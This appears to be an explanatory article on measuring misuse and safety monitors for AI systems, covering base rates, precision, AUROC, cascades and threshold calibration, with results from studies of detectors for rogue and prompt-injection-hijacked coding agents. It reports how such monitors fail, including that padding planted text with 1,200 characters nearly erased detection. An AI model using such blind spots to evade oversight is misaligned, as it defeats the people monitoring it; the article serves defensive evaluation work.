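*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors for coding agents that go rogue, for example by stealing data or installing a hidden backdoor. A detector built from 847 text patterns had an F1 of 0.65 on a balanced test, where it caught 86% of the rogue runs but also flagged 78% of the clean ones. If 8.1% of runs are rogue, only 8.9% of its alarms are real, so a flagged run is barely more likely to be rogue than one picked at random. A language model used as a judge catches 95.4% of rogue runs and flags 5.6% of clean ones, so about 60% of its alarms are real at the same rate of rogue runs.

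*PreAct-Bench* takes its 8% prevalence from studies of malicious queries to chatbots, and notes in a footnote that this is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Felicia and colleagues call their figure of 8.1% conservative because other benchmarks report higher failure rates, but those benchmarks largely consist of situations chosen to provoke failures. Both figures are probably far too high for the gravest misuse. The cascade that Cunningham and colleagues ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic flagged 0.05% of queries. If it caught 90% of the misuse it was designed for, that misuse made up at most about 0.06% of the traffic. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the language-model judge in *StepShield* would have a precision of 1.7%.

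A claim that a detector is precise "at realistic base rates" means little unless the reader knows the base rate and the kind of misuse. The base rate is also hard to estimate, because it depends on who decides what counts as misuse.

### Detectors of hijacked agents

The most thorough test of this problem for AI systems concerns hijacked agents. When an agent reads a web page or an email, it may follow an attacker's planted instructions instead of the user's. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, so developers have built detectors that check the *trace*, the record of its tool calls.

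Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, between 16% and 86% of the samples were attacks or other anomalies. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and six had no test on data from a second benchmark or source. Only four reported any measure that covers all thresholds. The audit relied on targeted searches, so it may have missed some evaluations.

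Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic traces from five domains such as banking and email. The test pool had 831 attacked traces and 825 harmless ones. They set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in its training data, without looking at the test data, and calculated precision assuming an attack rate of 2%. AlignmentCheck is a prompt from Meta that has a language model judge whether the agent's latest action serves the user's request. The table gives AlignmentCheck's results under its own decision rule.

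| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural (length of trace, variety of tools and so on) | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Combined (behaviour plus counts of each tool) | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Sequence model (tools in order, plus behaviour) | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
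| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |
| Word-based classifier (full text) | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |

The combined detector has an AUROC of 0.879, and about 80% of its alarms in the test pool were real, but at a 2% attack rate its precision would fall to 7.6%. An analyst would receive 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, of which about 15 would be real, or 12.2 false alarms for each true one. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision would be 0.4%.

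The word-based classifier's score, an apparent exception, probably reflects how AgentDrift's developers produced the data. They used a different template for each type of trace, and the classifier learned the templates. Its strongest sign of a harmless trace was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training traces and under 5% of attacked ones. Real attacks need not differ from harmless traces in this way.

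Precision also depended on which harmless cases were in the test. AgentDrift includes *hard negatives*, harmless cases that closely resemble misuse. The combined detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless traces and 38.7% of hard negatives, so its overall false-positive rate is another weighted average, like those in the previous section. With the recall and the 2% attack rate held fixed, the mix of harmless cases alone moves precision by a factor of three:

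| Harmless cases in the mix | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary traces only | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives, as in the test pool | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.039 |

For comparison, with the test pool's mix, cutting the attack rate from 2% to 1% would lower precision from 0.076 to about 0.039. A company whose ordinary users often do work that resembles attacks, such as a security firm, could therefore see about as many false alarms per real one as a company with half the attack rate. So Abbasi and colleagues ask evaluators to state the mix of harmless activity with every precision figure.

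### When error rates do not carry over

The formula is arithmetic, so it holds if R and F describe the traffic in question. In practice, people measure R and F on a test set and assume they will be the same in deployment.

A detector's precision at a new prevalence can sometimes be predicted well from its recall and false-positive rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) studied a detector that looks for economic announcements by finding sudden moves in stock-index futures, and checked its detections against official calendars. Announcements made up 100%, 82% and 10.5% of the candidate times in three sets, and precision was 100%, 91% and 18.3%. For the third set, the calculation predicted 17.7%, while averaging the first two precisions would have given 95.5%. However, the calculation used each set's own recall, so the result shows only that the false-positive rate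 carried over, and all three sets came from the same price series.

Abbasi and colleagues tested the assumption more severely. Their detectors ranked traces about as well on tasks they had not seen in training, but new tools did more harm. To simulate an agent acquiring new tools, the researchers hid the names of a growing share of the tools at test time and tracked AUROC.

| Detector | All tools known | No tools known |
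|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Behavioural | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The ranking reverses. The behavioural detector performs as well as before because it doesn't use tool names, while the best detector in the ordinary test becomes the worst. The crossover came when roughly half the tools were new, which seems plausible for an organisation that keeps connecting its agents to new services.

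False alarms grew even more, with the sequence model's false-positive rate rising from 4.5% to 73.7%. At a 2% attack rate, the formula gives a precision of 23.8% using the original test results. With the higher false-positive rate, precision would be at most 2.7%, which would require perfect recall.

Much of the failure arose because no training trace contained an unknown tool, so training never gave the sequence model's "unknown tool" input a sensible weight. Replacing a random fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training kept the false-positive rate between 5.3% and 7.0% however many names the researchers later hid. This fix is easy, but a test in which every tool is familiar doesn't show that it is needed.

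One detector used a pretrained language model to turn the text of each step into numbers, so it had no untrained input. Its false-positive rate was 0.1% in the ordinary test. When Abbasi and colleagues kept a whole domain out of training, that rate rose to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three domains, and recall fell to 62% and 34.5% in the other two. Resetting the thresholds on 200 unlabelled traces from the new domain did not fix the other detectors. The combined detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless traces on average, and the sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27% under one version of the procedure.

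Recall can also depend on the text the attacker writes. Several detectors had learned to associate attacks with shorter tool outputs. Adding 1,200 characters of padding to the planted text cut the combined detector's recall from 77% to 3% and the sequence model's to zero. The experiment measured only the detectors' scores, so it did not show whether padded attacks would still hijack an agent.

The harshest test ran the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. Every detector trained on AgentDrift had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52, which is about chance. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of harmless runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones. When those two rates are equal, precision equals prevalence, so a flagged run is no more likely to be hijacked than any other run.

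The same types of detector scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the task was possible. The highest scores are again partly due to the data, since at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones.

AlignmentCheck, which the researchers trained on neither benchmark, was much better at ranking the AgentDojo runs, with an AUROC of 0.93 using either language model. But at a 2% attack rate, its precision was only 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The plausible range for the Claude figure is wide, from 20% to 59%, because the benchmark has only 392 harmless runs. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so even these results may overstate its performance.

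It is unclear how much of this applies to real deployments. AgentDrift is synthetic and its domains share no tools, so familiar tools disappear unusually abruptly, and a similar experiment within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal. The two benchmarks also differ in too many ways to identify which difference made the detectors fail. Still, the results show that a precision calculated from benchmark error rates holds only if those rates carry over to deployment, and that it can be far too high. The operator therefore has to check the false-positive rate on its own traffic.

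### Police figures on reports of child-abuse images

Deployed systems rarely come with an outside count of how many alarms were real. Scanning for images of child sexual abuse is a partial exception. US platforms send suspected cases, many of them found automatically, to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes those with a German connection to Germany's federal criminal police (BKA). In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 of these reports and judged 106,353 (51.7%) relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint press release from the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

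The share was similar a year earlier. A government answer published by the Bundestag (2025) gives 89,336 relevant reports for 2023, which is 49.6% of the 180,287 total in a BKA chart. Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day in June 2026, about half of them not relevant.

The published totals don't show how many of the irrelevant reports were detector errors, although Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament quoted in that article, called that half false reports. Some presumably were errors. In other cases, the detector may have correctly flagged material that US law or the platform's rules prohibit but German law does not. If every relevant report was a correct detection, the system's precision on the material it is meant to detect could be anywhere from about 52% to nearly 100%. The totals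 may also include reports that began with a person's complaint, and platform staff may have removed some false alarms before reporting.

Clear errors do happen. According to Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, and admitted the mistake after the journalist asked about it. Differences between legal systems don't explain this case. However, it involved an automated police notice rather than a platform's report, and a single case is little evidence of how often such errors occur.

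Close to half of the reports lead to no criminal case in Germany. Anyone deciding whether to fix the detector needs to know which of these are false alarms and which are correct under US law, because a better detector would not remove the correct ones. The distinction matters less to an officer, who has to open the reports either way.

Even the low end of that range is far above a precision of 8.3%. By the formula, a system can reach it only if its false-positive rate is roughly as low as the prevalence of what it detects. For example, if one image in 100,000 were abusive, a detector with high recall could flag no more than about one in every 100,000 harmless images. Useful precision is possible when misuse is rare, but it requires a false-positive rate that few of the monitors described above come near.

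### Checking alarms in stages

Defenders of a noisy detector have a good reply to all this, which is that it can serve as the first stage of a cascade, where nobody acts on its alarms directly. Suppose the first stage has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and the second has 92% and 1%. On a million conversations with 1,000 cases of misuse:

| | Misuse | Harmless | Share that is misuse |
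|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | 911 | 500 | 64.6% |

The first stage has very low precision, but it raises the prevalence of misuse in the second stage's input almost twentyfold. Precision therefore rises from 8.4% for the second stage alone to about 65% for the cascade, while recall falls by only about one percentage point.

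This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that a harmless conversation flagged by the first stage is no more likely than any other harmless conversation to be flagged by the second. This is a strong assumption, because a chemistry student's question about toxins may trigger both stages for the same reason. If the second stage wrongly flags 5% of the harmless conversations it receives, instead of 1%, the cascade's precision falls to 27%. At 10%, it falls to 15%. In the worst case, all 9,990 harmless conversations that the second stage would ever flag are among the 49,950 that the first stage passes on. Precision is then back at 8.4%, and the first stage has saved computation but hasn't removed any false alarms.

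Correlation affects recall much less. The first stage misses 10 of the 1,000 misuse cases and the second misses 80, so the cascade catches between 910 and 920, depending on how many of the misses overlap.

The hijacked-agent study gives a reason to expect correlated false alarms. The behavioural detector, the combined detector and the sequence model all flagged hard negatives more often than ordinary harmless traces. If an operator used the combined detector as a first stage, hard negatives would rise from 27% of the harmless traces in the pool to about 55% of those reaching the second stage. A false-positive rate measured on the original mix would then be too low an estimate for the second stage.

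A badly designed cascade can even perform worse than its second stage alone. Felicia and colleagues combined their pattern-based detector with the language-model judge. The detector made the final decision whenever its confidence was high, including decisions that a run was rogue, and only uncertain cases went to the judge. Recall fell from the judge's 95.4% to 75.9%, and the false-positive rate rose from 5.6% to 44.4%. At their 8.1% rogue rate, these changes lower precision from about 60% to 13%. If the first stage had only been able to pass cases on, the judge could have cleared those false alarms.

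In the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues ran on production traffic, fewer than one in a hundred escalated queries ended in a flag. The second step was therefore very selective on escalated queries, which is where its selectivity matters. But a strict enough threshold can always produce a low flag rate by letting more misuse through, so the rate alone doesn't establish that the two steps' errors were close to independent.

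If people make the final check, their time sets a limit that no metric on a test set includes. Suppose the million conversations are one day's traffic and the reviewers can read 500 alarms a day, chosen at random. The number of real cases they find is 500 times the precision:

| Source of the alarms | Alarms per day | Precision | Misuse found in 500 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector (90% recall, 1% false positives) | 10,890 | 8.3% | 41 |
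| Cascade, second stage wrongly flags 10% of what it receives | 5,906 | 15.4% | 77 |
| Cascade, independent errors | 1,410 | 64.6% | 323 |

All three detect 90% or 91% of the misuse, but the reviewers find between 4% and 32% of it. They would find more by reading the highest-scoring alarms first, if the scores rank cases well. Hiring more reviewers would also help, but the single detector would need almost 22 times as many to clear its daily alarms, and that number would grow with traffic.

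The BKA seems to be facing this limit. Its staff are already overwhelmed by the number of reports, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The agency received roughly 205,000 reports in 2024 and passed on cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. The second figure doesn't measure precision, because the police also need a lead on who and where the suspect is, and several reports may concern the same person. But staff had to sort through all 205,000 reports to find those cases, and the annual number of reports had almost quadrupled since 2020.

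## Area under the curve and performance at the threshold in use

Because misuse is rare, operators usually need a very low false-positive rate, but AUROC also counts performance at thresholds that would flag most of the harmless conversations. One detector can therefore have a higher AUROC than another and still catch far less misuse at any threshold an operator would accept.

### What the area averages over

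An ROC curve plots a detector's recall on the vertical axis against its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold changes. To draw one, an evaluator sorts the test cases by score and starts with a threshold above the highest score. The detector flags nothing at that threshold, so the curve starts at (0, 0). The evaluator then lowers the threshold past one case at a time. Each misuse case moves the curve up by one divided by the number of misuse cases, and each harmless case moves it right by one divided by the number of harmless cases. Once the threshold is below every score, the detector flags everything and the curve ends at (1, 1). Random scores would produce a curve close to the diagonal.

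If R(F) is recall at the threshold that gives a false-positive rate of F, the area under the curve is

AUROC = ∫₀¹ R(F) dF

The area under the ROC curve is recall averaged evenly over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates below 1% can therefore add at most 0.01 to a score whose maximum is 1. At least half of the area comes from rates above 50%, because recall never falls as the false-positive rate rises.

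Take two detectors whose curves are made of straight lines. Detector X reaches 60% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, then rises evenly to (1, 1). It recognises 60% of misuse with great confidence and orders the remaining cases no better than chance. Detector Y climbs evenly to 95% recall at a false-positive rate of 10%, then rises evenly to (1, 1). Adding a triangle and a trapezium for each gives

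AUROC of X = ½ × 0.001 × 0.60 + 0.999 × (0.60 + 1) / 2 = 0.80

AUROC of Y = ½ × 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × (0.95 + 1) / 2 = 0.925

Y has a much higher AUROC, but at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, X catches 60% of misuse and Y catches about 1% (0.95 × 0.001 / 0.1). On a million conversations with 1,000 cases of misuse, each would raise about 1,000 false alarms, but X would find 600 cases and Y about 10. To find 600, Y would need a false-positive rate of 6.3%, or about 63,000 false alarms. The ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 6.6%, and Y's whole advantage in AUROC comes from rates above that.

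A very high AUROC does guarantee something. To the left of F the curve is no higher than R(F), and to the right it is no higher than 1, so AUROC is at most F × R(F) + (1 − F). Rearranging gives

R(F) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUROC) / F

An AUROC of 0.999 therefore guarantees at least 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it does not guarantee any recall at 0.1%. Y's AUROC of 0.925 does not guarantee any recall at false-positive rates below 7.5%.

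Real detectors also change places. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and had a language model write versions that ranged from indirect to blunt. Karne set each of seven detectors to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. For the indirect versions, the results were:

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
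|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 54% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 45% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 43% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 40% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 15% |

gpt-oss-safeguard has the highest recall but ranks only fourth by AUROC. Its lead in recall is a little uncertain, because it scores so many cases near 1 that numerical noise affects some verdicts, and Karne had to take a majority vote over three runs. The table also shows that a detector with an AUROC above 0.9 may still perform poorly in practice. The attention probe has an AUROC of 0.92 but misses more than half of the requests at this threshold.

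Moving the threshold changes the detectors' ranking again. Karne examined 344 requests that Google's Gemma 4 31B refused in blunt wording but answered in softer wording. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Qwen3Guard stopped none of them and ranked last of the seven detectors. At 10%, it stopped 259 and ranked second, while Latent Guard fell from second to sixth. An operator choosing between these two would first need to know its false-positive rate, but AUROC would favour Qwen3Guard whatever that rate was.

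### Measures for low false-positive rates

Privacy researchers ran into this problem several years earlier. In a *membership inference attack*, someone tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple attack that guessed correctly 60% of the time on a balanced test. Among the 1% of records the attack rated most likely to be training data, only 48% were, which is slightly worse than chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it correctly identified no training records.

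Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. On an ordinary axis, rates below 1% take up only the first hundredth of the width. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%, so a reader can see X's early rise. The advice seems to have caught on in that field. *LeakBoost* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of attack, calls the focus on low false-positive rates a convention and treats AUROC as supplemental.

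Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the easiest of these measures to use because it is the recall an operator would get at that setting. However, it is noisy. With 1,000 harmless test cases, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means exactly one false alarm, so one or two odd prompts determine the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues found recall at a single rate too noisy for comparing their bioweapons detectors, and ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false-positive rates. They used a *log-space AUROC*, which averages recall over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives each tenfold range equal weight.

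A *partial AUROC* uses only the part of the curve below some maximum rate α. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, set α at 10% and rescaled the area A under that part so that chance gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1:

partial AUROC = ½ × [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)]

For the two detectors in the worked example:

| Measure | Detector X | Detector Y |
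|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.925 |
| Partial AUROC, up to 10% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Log-space AUROC, 0.1% to 10% | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| Recall at 0.1% | 60% | 1% |
| Recall at 1% | 60% | 9.5% |
| Recall at 10% | 64% | 95% |

Both restricted areas rank X above Y, but the partial AUROC makes them look fairly close. Half of its range is above a 5% false positive rate, where few operators would run a detector that blocks requests. The log-space version shows the gap more clearly, but it doesn't show that Y is nearly useless at 0.1%.

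Alfano and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI found a milder reversal. Their probe reads the activations of the company's Beam model to detect cyber misuse. On 1,000 harmful and 750 harmless requests from the benchmark CyberSecEval, it had an AUROC of 0.962, against 0.948 to 0.957 for three language models used as classifiers. In partial AUROC, the probe scored 0.867 and the language models 0.877 to 0.893. These differences are small relative to the sampling error, particularly in AUROC, so the two kinds of detector may be tied overall. The language models were still probably better at low false positive rates, which the full AUROC didn't show. The result doesn't carry over to long agent sessions, where the probe was well ahead at locating harmful passages even when the comparison covered only false positive rates below 10%.

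There are reasonable arguments for continuing to report AUROC. A researcher comparing training methods may not know who will use the detector or how many false alarms they can tolerate. AUROC compares detectors without fixing a threshold, so it doesn't penalise a good detector for a badly chosen default threshold. It is also steadier than recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate because it uses every test case. Some detectors also run at high false-positive rates. Y would be a much better choice than X as the first stage of a cascade that can pass on 10% of harmless traffic, with 95% recall against 64%.

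A low AUROC is a weak reason to reject a detector. A detector that recognises 10% of misuse without any false alarms, and ranks everything else at random, has an AUROC of 0.55. It might still be more useful than a detector with an AUROC of 0.9 for automatically catching some of the worst cases. It is therefore fine to report AUROC alongside recall at one or two low false-alarm rates, but it can't replace those figures.

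### Thresholds set on one kind of traffic

Suppose an evaluator reports 54% recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. The operator can get that result only with a threshold that flags 1% of its own harmless traffic, and the threshold from the test may flag a different share.

Alfano and colleagues set their probe to flag at most 5% of harmless agent sessions in a validation set, then left the threshold alone. On the test set as a whole it flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions, very close to the target. By source, the picture was different:

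| Harmless sessions | Share flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a separate set of coding sessions | 0.6% |
| Synthetic test sessions | 2.5% |
| Sessions from deployment | 6.9% |
| Sessions from the data vendor Handshake | 9.6% |
| Sessions from the red-teaming firm Gray Swan | 19.3% |

The last figure has a standard error of almost nine points, so the true rate for Gray Swan's sessions could be much lower. Even without that row, the rate varies about seventeenfold. A company running a coding assistant could probably loosen the threshold and catch more misuse. A company whose users resemble Handshake's would get nearly twice as many false alarms as it planned for.

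A threshold can flag a different share of prompts even when the two kinds of traffic look similar. Karne repeated the calibration with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. The thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat prompts flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. Stricter thresholds brought the rate back to 1%, but Qwen3Guard then missed 330 of the 344 requests that Gemma answered in softer wording, up from 245.

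The false-positive rate varies somewhat even when the traffic stays the same, because any calibration set is a sample. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) tests a detector of watermarks in AI output, which is a different task with the same calibration problem. Over 20 random splits of the data into groups of 200 and 800, the actual false-positive rate ranged from 2.4% to 8.6% against a target of 5%.

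*Conformal calibration* sets a threshold with a formal guarantee on the false positive rate. The operator scores n harmless cases and, for a target rate α, puts the threshold at the k-th highest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. If a new harmless case comes from the same source, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is at most k / (n + 1), which is no more than α. With 999 harmless cases and a target of 0.1%, the threshold is the highest score. With fewer cases, the only way to guarantee 0.1% is to flag nothing.

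*ConformalGuard* (2026), which applies the method to phishing emails, notes that the guarantee controls how often legitimate messages trigger an action but does not ensure any level of recall. The guarantee also depends on new harmless cases resembling the calibration cases, which was the difficulty with LMSYS.

Recalibrating a detector to control false positives can severely reduce its recall. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, a paper for ICML 2026, Punjabi audited five classifiers: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. Recalibrating them with a conformal method based on paraphrases brought false-positive rates to between 11% and 23%, but detection rates on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful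 requests, fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

With a separate threshold set for each prompt, four of the five classifiers detected only 10% to 14% of harmful prompts, about as often as they flagged harmless text. Llama Guard 4 still detected 42%. This suggests that much of the high detection at default settings came from thresholds loose enough to flag many harmless prompts too. The per-prompt thresholds may account for part of the drop, and a single threshold tuned on ordinary traffic might preserve more recall.

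Punjabi took the prompts behind the 5% to 92% false alarm rates from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, whose developers chose harmless requests that look dangerous, so the rates are not an estimate of false alarms in ordinary use. Cunningham and colleagues, who use OR-Bench prompts, likewise expect them to trigger far more false positives than typical users would. In Karne's tests, four text classifiers with thresholds set on WildChat flagged between 0% and 4% of XSTest's safe prompts. Punjabi's audit is better evidence about default settings. Those settings put the five classifiers at such different points on their curves that the resulting detection rates are a poor guide to which classifier is better.

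Recalibration can restore the intended false-positive rate, but it can't restore a detector's ability to rank misuse above harmless cases, which the detectors of hijacked agents lost on an unfamiliar benchmark. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much of this ability is lost when the data come from a new source. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, instructions planted in emails or web pages, and ordinary requests, and trained linear probes to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones.

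In standard cross-validation, an evaluator splits the pooled data at random, so every source in the test set also appears in training. Fomin compared this with holding out one whole dataset at a time. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, holding out whole datasets lowered the pooled AUROC from 0.996 to 0.912. Across the four models Fomin tested, standard cross-validation overstated the pooled AUROC by 0.080 to 0.165.

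Gaps on single datasets were often larger, though Fomin measured them in accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the AUROC figures. Three of the six datasets with an official test split show the range:

| Dataset | Accuracy when the source was in training | Accuracy when it was held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

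The most likely explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognise datasets. Six datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so a prompt's source often revealed its label. A separate classifier identified the dataset from the same activations 89% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

A probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.912 may still perform too poorly at the threshold in use to be deployed. At a false-positive rate of 3% on harmless datasets, the probe caught 56% of jailbreaks, compared with 29% for Llama Guard. At 0.4%, it caught 20%, compared with 49% for Meta's PromptGuard 2. Here too, the best threshold depended on the dataset, with F1 highest at 0.01 on some datasets and at 0.73 on another. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, probes flagged 0.4% of the harmless instructions in one held-out dataset and 17.4%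 of the emails in another, so an operator that screens email would have learned little from the first figure.

### How much harmless data a low rate needs

An operator that wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% must also be able to check that it has one. Suppose a detector's true rate is F and the evaluator tests it on n independent harmless cases. The chance of seeing no false alarms at all is (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for F:

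(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small F, ln(1 − F) is close to −F, so F ≈ 3 / n. This is the *rule of three*. Medical researchers use it for side effects that no patient in a trial experienced. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers, warns that seeing no cases of a side effect does not show that the treatment never causes it.

With 3,000 harmless cases and no false alarms, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. Many benchmarks have only a few hundred harmless prompts:

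| Harmless cases, none flagged | Upper bound on the false-positive rate | False alarms this allows per million harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

*BELLS-O*, for example, has 300 harmless prompts. A detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, which gave the earlier example detector a precision of 8% at a prevalence of 0.1%. GPT-5.2 flagged one of the 300, a rate of 0.3%, and the same kind of calculation puts the upper bound on its false-positive rate at about 1.6%.

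In Karne's tests, WildGuard flagged none of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest at a threshold set to flag 1% of WildChat. The two results are compatible, because if WildGuard's true false-positive rate on XSTest were also 1%, it would still flag none of the 250 prompts about 8% of the time.

Measuring a low false alarm rate takes more data than bounding it. The relative error of a measured rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of false alarms, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 false alarms. At a true rate of 0.1%, that means 100,000 harmless cases. Karne's pool of 10,000 is large for this research, and it is enough to set a threshold at a 1% false alarm rate, where 100 prompts score above the threshold. At 0.1%, only ten prompts score above it, and the relative error is about 32%.

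The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten paraphrases of one prompt provide less information than ten separate prompts, because a detector that accepts one version will often accept the others. If the test consists of paraphrases of 150 prompts, the safe choice is to use n = 150, which gives a bound of 2% however many paraphrases there are.

A bound also applies only to the kind of traffic in the sample. Alfano and colleagues tested a language model, GLM-5.3 Flash, that flagged none of the 3,217 coding sessions in SWE-chat. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.09% on its flag rate there, and they report 0.12%, using a slightly more cautious interval. But when they calibrated the model to the same 5% target on their main data, it flagged 5.3% of harmless test sessions. They scored those sessions piece by piece instead of whole, which may explain some of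 the difference. Still, a company that expects long security-related sessions shouldn't rely on the SWE-chat figure.

Operators are better placed than benchmark developers to collect enough harmless cases, because nearly all of their traffic is harmless. They can run a detector on 100,000 recent conversations without acting on its flags. If it flags 150, its false-positive rate on that traffic is at most about 0.15%, even if every flag is a false alarm. Reviewing those 150 would show how many were false alarms, with far less work than labelling the whole sample.

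## What is counted as a case and who decides it was misuse

A detector that flags 150 of 100,000 conversations has a flag rate of 0.15% of conversations. The same flags would be a smaller share of messages and probably a larger share of accounts. A reviewer also has to judge which of the 150 are misuse, and two reviewers with different definitions of misuse can arrive at different false-positive rates for the same detector.

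### Messages, conversations and accounts

Suppose a detector scores every message with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the operator treats a session as suspicious if any message in it triggers a flag. If the errors are independent, the chance that a harmless session of n messages gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

A detector can look accurate on single messages and still flag many harmless sessions. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and flags each message independently, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless session of 200 messages is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%. Sessions of that length are not unusual for a coding agent. Repetition raises recall in the same way. If the detector catches only 20% of harmful messages, someone who sends 20 of them gets at least one flag with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 99%.

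Errors are rarely independent, though. A detector that mistakes one message about network scanning for an attack will probably make the same mistake on the next one. Suppose all the false alarms fall in 1% of harmless sessions, where the detector flags 10% of messages, and that it catches 80% of the messages from a quarter of misusers and none from the rest. The averages per message are still 0.1% and 20%, but the results per session change completely:

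| How the errors fall | Harmless sessions with a flag | Harmless sessions with three or more | Misusers with a flag | Misusers with three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 18% | 0.1% | 99% | 79% |
| Clustered, as above | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Same verdict on every message in a session | 0.1% | 0.1% | 20% | 20% |

Clustering lowers both figures because a session counts only once, however many flags it gets. It also determines whether an operator gains by waiting for several flags. Requiring three flags instead of one removes nearly all the false alarms and loses only a fifth of the misusers if errors are independent, but it makes no difference if errors are clustered, because the harmless sessions that get one flag get many. The hard negatives described earlier suggest that real false alarms are at least partly clustered. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a rate per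 session from a rate per message and has to count sessions directly.

A rule that marks an account as suspicious after a fixed number of flags also affects large and small accounts differently. A company that sends 100,000 harmless messages a week would get about 100 false flags at a rate of 0.1%, so a threshold of one or three flags would mark it as suspicious every week. If a thief used the company's account to send 500 harmful messages in a week and the detector caught 20% of them, the number of flags that week would double to about 200. An operator that compared the account with its own past would notice the increase.

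The unit also affects how much each misuser counts. In 2026 Anthropic traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single API customer, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026). A detector that caught this customer but missed 1,000 others with one violation each would have a recall of 99% by violation and 0.1% by customer. The first figure better reflects the amount of abusive material, while the second better reflects the number of people an investigator would want to find.

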